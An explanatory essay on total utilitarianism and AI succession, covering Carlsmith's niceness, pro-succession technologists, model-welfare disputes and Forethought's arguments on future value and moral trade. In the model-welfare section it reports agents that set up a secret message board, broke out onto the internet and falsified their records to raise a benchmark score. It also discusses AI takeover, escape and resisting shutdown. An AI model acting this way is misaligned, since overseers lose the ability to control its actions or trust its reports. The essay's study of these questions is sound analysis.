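The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is about how agents with different values should treat one another. One of the essays, *Being nicer than Clippy*, compares total utilitarians with Clippy, his name for an AI that wants only paperclips. Clippy would kill us to make paperclips from our atoms, and a utilitarian with the same power would kill us to make hedonium. "The utilitarians have paperclipper problems, too", he writes. He argues that human bodies are unlikely to be the best way to make whichever substance a powerful agent prefers.

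Giving an AI better goals for the universe would not make it safe. Carlsmith separates two fears that people often combine. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will decide what happens to the rest of the universe and fill it with worthless things. Filling the universe with hedonium might remove the second fear, at least for a hedonist, but not the first.

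To explain what is missing, Carlsmith uses a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. Fridman could escape and take over their world. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them all on the way out. Carlsmith takes niceness to include giving some weight to what others want just because they want it, so the aliens' wish to live is a reason not to kill them, even if their atoms would be more useful elsewhere.

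Carlsmith thinks we should give weight to more than others' preferences. A pure preference utilitarian, who cares only about satisfying everybody's wishes, runs into trouble with sadists, paperclip maximisers and people who might never exist. Carlsmith's niceness also includes respect for boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home and property. He compares it to political liberalism, which lets people with different values live together without first agreeing on what is best.

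His main example is a society like ours with an additional group, the humans-who-like-paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens. A liberal has no complaint about this, but a utilitarian does, because the gardens could contain something better. The utilitarian would have the same complaint about stamp collecting or trashy television.

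Carlsmith then supposes that these people are unusually clever and productive. They grow rich through honest trade, which also makes everybody else richer, until they own most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a very large "backyard" in which to pursue love, art or anything else, while nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He considers this a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of catastrophe from murder, since nobody now owns those galaxies. He thinks it does not justify the violence we could use against an invader.

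If the group liked hedonium instead of paperclips, the example would describe total utilitarians who respected other people's property. They could fill the distant galaxies with bliss and leave us alone. But they would have to add respect for property to their theory, because under the total view alone they should take the gardens too.

Carlsmith notes in a footnote that boundaries that give way when the stakes are high enough face the same problem as utilitarianism. If killing one person is justified only by a benefit as great as saving a million lives, killing eight billion people requires a benefit as great as saving 8 × 10¹⁵ lives. That is far below Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated lives per century, so the boundary would not protect humanity if creating a life counts as much as saving one.

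Boundaries may not keep humans in the future even if nobody ever violates them. If humans voluntarily sold 1% of their remaining property to machines every year, after 500 years they would own about 0.7% of what they started with. Carlsmith accepts that love, joy and even consciousness could vanish from a world in which nobody broke a law. A good future therefore also needs people or machines who care about these things and have enough power to keep them. He adds that nobody has settled where the boundaries lie, for instance whether a state could tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers.

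Carlsmith would extend niceness to AIs whose values differ from ours. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to consult all of humanity, partly out of fairness. If we already share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally, Carlsmith thinks the same reasons plausibly apply to them, and that leaving them out only because they are not human would be prejudice. He is open to respecting some AIs that are not sentient, because he doubts our present idea of consciousness is clear enough to settle who counts. Including AIs could greatly weaken humanity's position if digital minds came to outnumber us.

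He also thinks tolerance has practical benefits, because it helps groups of roughly equal strength avoid fighting. Those benefits would shrink if one side became far stronger, but he expects that humans and AIs may be close enough in power for tolerance to still help during part of the transition. He also expects that AIs with a fair stake in the result would have more reason to cooperate.

### Technologists who welcome succession

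Some people who build or promote AI do not mind if it takes over. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He gave four reasons for thinking that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
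2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four parts of Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable, but replied that they left many possible futures open. Someone who disliked the tsar in the 1900s, he said, would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. He also pointed out that the Nazis were human, so regarding AIs as part of humanity would not be enough to make us comfortable about giving them power. Sutton agreed that outcomes could be good or bad. His argument therefore gives no reason to welcome succession, and people still have good reason to try to influence what kind they get.

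Sutton welcomes it because, he said, people will understand the minds they design and can change them deliberately, whereas humans, animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work. He described this change as one of the four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He said that we should be proud to bring it about, and that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he said that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

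He also gave Patel two less cosmic reasons. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change, and he finds it aggressive for people to insist that the future must go their way. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. But he told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because a change that will happen whatever people choose is not voluntary.

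Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the purpose of developing advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". He has described this successor as cleverer and more capable than all of humanity, better at surviving, and "(subsequently)" of greater moral value. The word "subsequently" suggests that he expects moral value to come from greater abilities. He cares about consciousness but does not propose to judge successors by how much happiness they produce. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea, at which the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could be "just a tool for us".

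Google co-founder Larry Page is the most powerful person linked to this view, but the evidence is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Tegmark summarized Page's position as the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. A step could be natural without being desirable, since natural selection produced parasites as well as people. In the same article, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people hold such beliefs, but that they are in positions of great influence.

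The cosmologist Martin Rees comes closer to a welfare argument. The title of his conversation with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes succession depend on whether the machines have experiences. Shiller's philosophical defence of replacement also appeals to better lives. But a person can count consciousness in a successor's favour without accepting that well-being should be added up across the universe.

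Most of these people are far from total utilitarianism. Sutton, Faggella and Page, as Tegmark reports him, have reached a conclusion like the total utilitarian's mainly by valuing intelligence or by trusting the direction of evolution. Hedonium would be a poor successor by Sutton's or Faggella's standards, because it cannot design anything, write a theorem or defend itself, but a hedonistic total utilitarian would prefer it to any civilisation of brilliant machines that was less happy. A hedonist would also see no value in a machine that understood the whole universe but felt nothing, even though it would complete Sutton's transition to designed intelligence.

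### Whether the safety movement favours extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, charges that many people in the AI safety movement are pro-extinction too. Torres says they oppose an AI that would kill us and waste the universe, but would accept our species disappearing if the right kind of posthumans took over. Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which humanity disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who cares about the total value in the future has an overwhelming reason to prevent final extinction but may not much mind terminal extinction.

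There is good evidence for part of this charge. Yudkowsky accepted in the 1990s that superintelligences might rightly take humanity apart. Bostrom defined existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord wanted "humanity" to include worthy successors. Christiano wrote that people on both sides of his question could want "the universe to be filled with morally valuable AI eventually". In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. He also considers whether they would be conscious or have art. He expects any powerful AI to study physics, because even a paperclip maximiser would find it useful, but he is less sure about music.

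However, not all of these writers want humans to disappear. A universe can contain a great many AIs and still have people in it. The title of Carlsmith's episode on Faggella's interview show, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, described something that living people could belong to. Accepting that our descendants might one day choose to become something else is also very different from killing the people alive now, which most safety researchers are trying to prevent. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession* on LessWrong, one commenter warned against irreversible changes but thought it illegitimate to rule out every form of succession today.

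Torres could answer that good intentions may not matter much. If safety researchers build a superintelligence that obeys its makers, and the makers want a posthuman future, ordinary humans could still be displaced. This worry is reasonable, and Carlsmith's boundaries would not fully remove it, since people can lose nearly everything through lawful sales. But it supports a complaint about who controls the technology and what they plan to do, which will be true of some people in the movement and false of others. The charge is most accurate against committed total utilitarians, who can value human survival only for what it adds to total utility.

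### The dispute over model welfare

By 2026 AI companies had to decide how to treat systems they were already selling. In January Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. In it, the company says it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but thinks the issue is "live enough to warrant caution". In February Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3, a model it was retiring, about its preferences. The model asked to keep sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a blog.

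In October Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), the rule covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty for no apparent reason, so users can still swear at a chatbot that annoys them.

A few weeks before the ban, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had attacked Anthropic's approach in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He wrote that AIs do not feel or suffer. He objected that Anthropic trains Claude on a text that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and that people then treat Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a sign that it may have an inner life. Such statements are poor evidence, as he says, but so are denials from a model trained to deny having feelings. His objection therefore cannot show that Claude feels nothing.

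He argues that consciousness probably depends on biology. Living things have to keep themselves alive and stable, and he thinks experience evolved to help them do it. Language models don't have to do this. But he also writes that the science is unsettled and that consciousness "may" arise only in living systems, which is much weaker than his opening claim that AIs are not conscious. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought a conscious computer was possible in principle.

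Suleyman thinks a system that believes it has rights, and that humans are violating them, may be impossible to control, whether or not it feels anything. As an example of what agents can already do, he describes about 1,200 AI agents instructed to get the highest possible score on a benchmark. They built a secret message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified their records. He asks readers to imagine that they had also believed they were unfairly imprisoned.

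The example shows that capable agents can be dangerous, but on his account these agents acted only to get a better score. It provides no evidence about whether training a model to think about its welfare makes it more likely to rebel. Such training might even make rebellion less likely, if Carlsmith is right that AIs with a fair stake in society would have more reason to cooperate.

In an interview that TechSpot reported on 1 December, Suleyman called efforts to protect model welfare "very dangerous". Asked whether Microsoft would do anything similar, he said, "Not while I'm around." He particularly objected to telling a model during training that its makers will consider its feelings and needs, and to guidance that allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) adds that Microsoft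 is drafting a code that would forbid its systems from resisting shutdown or avoiding oversight.

Forbidding users to be cruel to a model is different from telling the model that it has rights. Anthropic's ban restricts what people do and gives Claude no power over them, so a company could adopt both the ban and Microsoft's rules on shutdown. Christiano draws the same distinction between caring about an AI's welfare and letting it have its way. Welfare and control are harder to separate if a model has a strong interest in continuing to exist, because shutting it down might then wrong it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them.

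For a total utilitarian, the size of the future makes even small effects important. If 10⁴⁵ future lives are possible, as estimated earlier, raising the risk of losing them all by one in a billion would mean 10³⁶ fewer lives in expectation, which would far outweigh any suffering that today's models could experience. If welfare training increases that risk at all, and does no good in the long run, Suleyman's policy is better. But most of those lives would be digital. If ignoring the welfare of early models made later generations even slightly more likely to ignore the suffering of 10⁴⁵ digital minds, the same reasoning could support Anthropic's policy just as strongly. Nobody has measured how welfare training affects the risk of losing those lives, or how the treatment of early models affects the treatment of later ones.

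## Does a compromise keep nearly all the value? 2013 to 2026

If no AI takes over and people decide what to do with the universe, they will probably use it for things they already want, such as long lives, families, wealth, art and exploration. A total utilitarian would welcome that future as far better than an empty universe, but might still count it as a small fraction of the value that was possible. In the example with 1,000 units of energy, a human world held 10 units of well-being and a world of optimised minds held 1,000. Shulman and Bostrom's policy of leaving 99.99% of resources to digital minds would keep nearly all of the 1,000, but only if whoever controlled that share chose to use it for well-being.

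### Survival and the path afterwards

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead argued that what matters most is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He counted any "valuable successors" as our descendants, whether or not they were human. He pictured the path as a set of graphs of wealth, happiness, science and so on over time. An existential catastrophe would change the graphs drastically, but smaller changes could also last. For example, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, but the one they wrote is now hard to amend. Teaching the next generation slightly better values might similarly make the whole future slightly better.

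Beckstead concluded that Bostrom's maxipok rule does not follow from the size of the future. Preventing extinction would do more good than improving the future by a thousandth, but the small improvement might be much easier to achieve.

Bostrom replied in an email at the end of Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He also raised the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, in which case humanity mainly has to survive in reasonable shape. But he agreed that more gradual differences could matter, and suggested aiming for a civilisation that people could trust to resolve moral uncertainty where possible and otherwise to find widely acceptable compromises.

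### Splitting an action's effect in two

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, calls Bostrom's view "Dichotomy" and argues against it. Dichotomy is the claim that the future will almost certainly be worth either very little or some very large amount, and that nothing we do can give it a value in between.

To see what depends on this, let b be a baseline action, such as wasting the time or money you control, and let x be the action you are considering. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if you do x and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe counts as zero, x improves the expected value of the future by

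P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is its "trajectory impact", the gain from making a surviving civilisation better.

Suppose terrorists could soon make weapons that kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government to stop them. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5% at every later time. If a surviving civilisation would otherwise be worth 100, then

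existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1

trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The world government makes the future worse by 4, although it is the right choice under maxipok. It would be worth having only if it lowered the value of the future by less than 1%.

The same formula shows why a total utilitarian might care more about what people do with the future than about whether they survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then spend all 1,000 units of energy on human lives, for a total value of 10. Removing the risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected value. Persuading people to give 1% of the energy to optimised minds would raise the value of survival from 10 to 19.9, adding 0.8 × 9.9, or about 8, to the expected value.

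If Dichotomy is true, such gains are impossible or too small to matter. Forethought considers three reasons to believe it: that surviving civilisations converge on the good, that value has an upper limit, and that the best use of resources is far better than any other.

### Whether people would converge on the best future

On the most hopeful view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. If so, a total utilitarian could protect humanity and wait. Forethought objects that an immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might discover what is good and not care. He might also avoid acquiring moral knowledge if he knew it would change what he wanted.

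Growing wealth gives a better reason for optimism. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

U = 100√x + y

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Once they have spent 2,500 units on themselves, another unit brings more satisfaction if they spend it on doing good. Someone with 10,000 units would therefore give away 75% of it, and someone with a million would give away 99.75%. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even a weak wish to do good could direct nearly all their resources.

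But the argument shows only that most resources will go to whichever wishes are hardest to satisfy, and those might not be moral ones. A person might want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Many people might each want to be the richest, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. Others might want to build endless temples to their god. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds some weak evidence from today's billionaires. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

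People who do want to promote the good may also disagree more as their powers grow. Theories of well-being that agree on the value of health favour very different minds once someone can design minds from scratch. Even two classical utilitarians might want different universes, because they would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast range of possible experiences are best. If there are no moral facts to guide them, they have no particular reason to reach the same answers, and each might consider the other's hedonium nearly worthless.

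People's choices today do not closely follow the total view. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had continued to have at least four children each, as they did for most of the nineteenth century. On the total view, the choice to have smaller families has arguably prevented an enormous amount of well-being, but few people would call this a moral disaster.

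MacAskill once thought that, if we survive, the future would achieve on average less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These are his personal estimates of value under whatever moral view is correct, so they do not measure how far an ordinary human future falls short of hedonium. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the value of the future as the probability of surviving multiplied by how well things go if we do. If things go 10% as well as they could, even certain survival leaves 90% of the value unrealised.

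A future can be very good even if it achieves only a small fraction of the best possible value. One contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value as barren. Even without any harm or pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, but its joy and freedom would still be real. People living in such a future would therefore have a great deal to lose if they were replaced.

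### An upper limit on value

A happy human future could be close to the best one if there is a limit to how good any future can be. On bounded total utilitarianism, one first adds up everybody's well-being and then applies a function f that always rises but never passes a fixed ceiling:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

A simple choice of f for happy worlds is S/(S + 1), where S is the sum of well-being in some suitable unit. If a human future has S = 99, its value is 0.99. A hedonium future with a hundred times as much well-being has S = 9,900 and a value of about 0.9999. The human future then has about 99% of the value of the hedonium future, instead of the 1% it would have if value were proportional to S.

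This makes risky attempts at replacement a bad idea. A plan to convert everything to hedonium that had a 2% chance of leaving an empty universe would be worth only 0.98, less than leaving the humans alone. But a plan that was certain to succeed would still be better than the human future, because the cap on value reduces the benefit of replacement without removing it. Beckstead notes that utilitarians who cap value differ from ordinary utilitarians most clearly in how they treat risk.

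MacAskill explained the appeal of a ceiling on value in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate. He imagined a "Common-sense Eutopia" in which a very large population has excellent lives, free of war, but never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in five billion years. Civilisation could reach about 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to size, the eutopia is worse than a gamble that has slightly more than one chance in 10²² of producing an ideal society around every star and otherwise ends in extinction. He thought preferring this gamble "seems wild".

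The problem remains at larger probabilities. MacAskill also disliked a gamble with a 10% chance of a eutopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, even though it doubles the expected size. But he called views on which extra lives add less and less value "also really problematic", and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

Beckstead tests the intuition behind a ceiling by comparing two cases about settling another planet. In the Extra Colony, people settle a second planet while the Earth is still habitable, and life on both lasts another billion years. In the Last Colony, they settle it just as the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so civilisation lasts a billion years longer than it otherwise would. The Last Colony seems much more important, even though the new planet holds the same number of lives in both cases. This suggests that people care more about civilisation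 continuing than about its size, and someone with that view might be content with a single galaxy.

But in the Delayed Colony, the settlers sleep through a billion-year journey and arrive after life on Earth has ended. The delay makes civilisation last longer, yet it hardly seems to make the new planet more worth settling. Beckstead is inclined to conclude that we should value the Extra Colony more rather than the Last Colony less. If he is right, anyone content with one thriving galaxy undervalues the others.

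Forethought also raises several other objections to defending Dichotomy with a ceiling. The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that we have not already reached it. And if the sum includes everyone in the universe, the right choice on Earth may depend on how many happy aliens there are. Under S/(S + 1), with a billion units of well-being elsewhere, hedonium would again add about a hundred times as much value as the human future. The average view similarly comes to agree with the total view in a large universe.

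This last problem depends on the shape of the curve. Forethought's own example of a bounded function is the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens much faster. On that curve, a human future that adds 3 units of well-being gains more than 99% of the value any future could add, regardless of how many happy aliens exist.

Suffering raises a more serious difficulty, because it could turn a ceiling on goodness, meant to show that a human future is good enough, into an argument for extinction. A hell ten times larger is plausibly ten times worse, even though a paradise ten times larger may not seem ten times better. If goodness has a ceiling near the common-sense eutopia and badness has no floor, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Human survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that worst future were even slightly above one in 10²².

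### A best use of resources far above the rest

Dichotomy might also be true because the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other likely use. Forethought uses "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If classical hedonism is correct, valorium is hedonium. Even a happy and humane civilisation would then produce almost no value compared with one that filled the universe with hedonium.

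Forethought requires a gap of more than a thousandfold between near-best uses and the average of the other likely good ones, so the hundredfold advantage of optimised minds in the running example would not be enough. Bostrom's estimates of how many simulated and biological people the supercluster could hold differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. But people who settle other galaxies may well run digital minds there, and hedonium's advantage over those minds would be much smaller.

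The gap also need not be huge just because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Forethought points out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but General Motors makes cars because it is trying to.

Evidence about the intensity of pleasure is mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness tend to grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each equal increase in light adds less. Both could be true if some kinds of experience are far better than others. Holding a newborn may be many times better than eating ice cream, even though holding twins is not twice as good as holding one baby.

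Forethought also proposes a choice between two ways to spend ten years. In the first, you feel as good the whole time as you did in the best experiences of your life. In the second, you have the best experience possible for three days and feel neutral for the rest. Ten years contains about 1,200 periods of three days, so anyone who prefers the first option for the sake of their own well-being implies that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as their own best. Forethought thinks the first option is better, or at least not clearly worse. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, since we did not evolve to feel as good as possible.

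None of this evidence measures how much energy a pleasure requires, which Knutsson distinguished from how intense the pleasure is. Forethought is agnostic about whether the gap exists, which seems right.

Even a huge gap would not establish Dichotomy, because different groups might control different parts of space. If hedonists controlled 30% of the reachable galaxies and filled them with hedonium, the future would have about 30% of the value a hedonist could hope for. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how people divided the resources.

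### Trade between people with different values

When resources are divided, each side can gain more than its own share by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria, who cares mostly about animals, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and Paul, who cares mostly about the poor, agrees to become a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other values highly, and both think the world is better as a result. Even direct opponents can trade. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, they may both prefer that both donations go to Oxfam.

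Forethought applies this to galaxies. Suppose most people want something like the common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the total utilitarians everything else, which would give both groups nearly all they wanted. Bostrom suggested the same division in 2014, but here the two groups reach it by trading. The total utilitarians could offer nearby stars, or resources that living people can use soon.

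How much each side gains depends on what the other side wants. Suppose a hedonist maximiser and another group each start with half the reachable galaxies. The table gives the share of its ideal future that each side gets:

| What the other group wants | Maximiser, without trade | Maximiser, with trade | Other group, without trade | Other group, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thriving human galaxy | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100%, plus the payment |
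| As many biological humans as possible | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| As much wisdom as possible | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

In the first row, the humanists have about ten billion galaxies they hardly care about, so even a small offer in exchange for them is worth accepting. In the second row, every galaxy one side gains is a full loss to the other. The last row assumes that the two sides can create minds with 80% as much bliss and 80% as much wisdom per unit of energy as minds designed for bliss or wisdom alone. If adding wisdom more than doubled the energy needed for the same amount of pleasure, the hedonists would do better to keep their half and fill it with hedonium.

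Forethought thinks such hybrids are unlikely to help much when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. Similar views can make trade harder. Two people who value worship but believe in different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two hedonists who disagree about how to make hedonium would have the same problem.

A maximiser would also have to compete for the galaxies that humanists gave up once they were satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that for every person with altruistic preferences, about ten will have some other wish that grows in proportion to resources, such as owning more galaxies. If everyone in both groups bought an equal share, the altruists would get about a tenth, and total utilitarians might be only some of the altruists. So even if trade with humanists worked perfectly, most of the universe could still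 go to people with those other wishes.

Trading also requires two kinds of trust, according to Ord: that the other side will do what it promised, and that it would not have done so anyway. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to become a vegetarian. Ord also gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Humanists might similarly claim to want distant galaxies that they would never have used, just to get something in return for giving them up.

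He also remarks that most forms of consequentialism tell people to break a deal if nobody can enforce it and their reputation will not suffer, which would make total utilitarians hard to make deals with unless there is some means of enforcement. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break. Distance might also help, since Forethought finds it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. If so, the first division of space might last indefinitely. In Tremlett's debate, however, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction this century is at least as likely as this kind of permanence.

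Forethought also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to moral views that are easy to satisfy. This extends the earlier argument for keeping a reserve as a hedge to cover many views at once.

### Threats and unequal power

Wealth makes threats possible as well as trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Total utilitarians are especially vulnerable to such threats because suffering anywhere counts against their total. Someone could threaten to fill a galaxy with minds in agony unless the utilitarians hand over ten galaxies.

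Forethought argues that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. In the earlier comparison of hedonium with dolorium, if a unit of energy could produce a hundred times as much pain as pleasure, using 1% of the energy for pain would make the future worse than an empty universe.

A ceiling on value may not help, because if goods and bads have separate, equal ceilings, a large enough future might reach both and have a net value of zero. Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out, because people who refuse to make threats may gradually lose resources to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely, and that little public work on it exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage them.

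Unequal power can prevent good trades. If only a few people control the future, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view or wants to bargain on its behalf. Under majority rule, voters might ban something that they do not value but a minority values enormously. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this with the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as a ban on the best goods money can buy. A majority that found hedonium repellent might ban it even in galaxies that nobody else would ever visit.

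People who are not yet rich might accept health, comfort and a long life as their share of a bargain and leave the distant galaxies to others. Once they have all that, they may want the galaxies too, so a total utilitarian has a reason to settle the terms early. Humans have a stronger reason to settle early, because in Ord's account both sides must prefer the trade to no trade. A machine that wanted only hedonium and could take every galaxy at no risk would not prefer any trade that left one to us.
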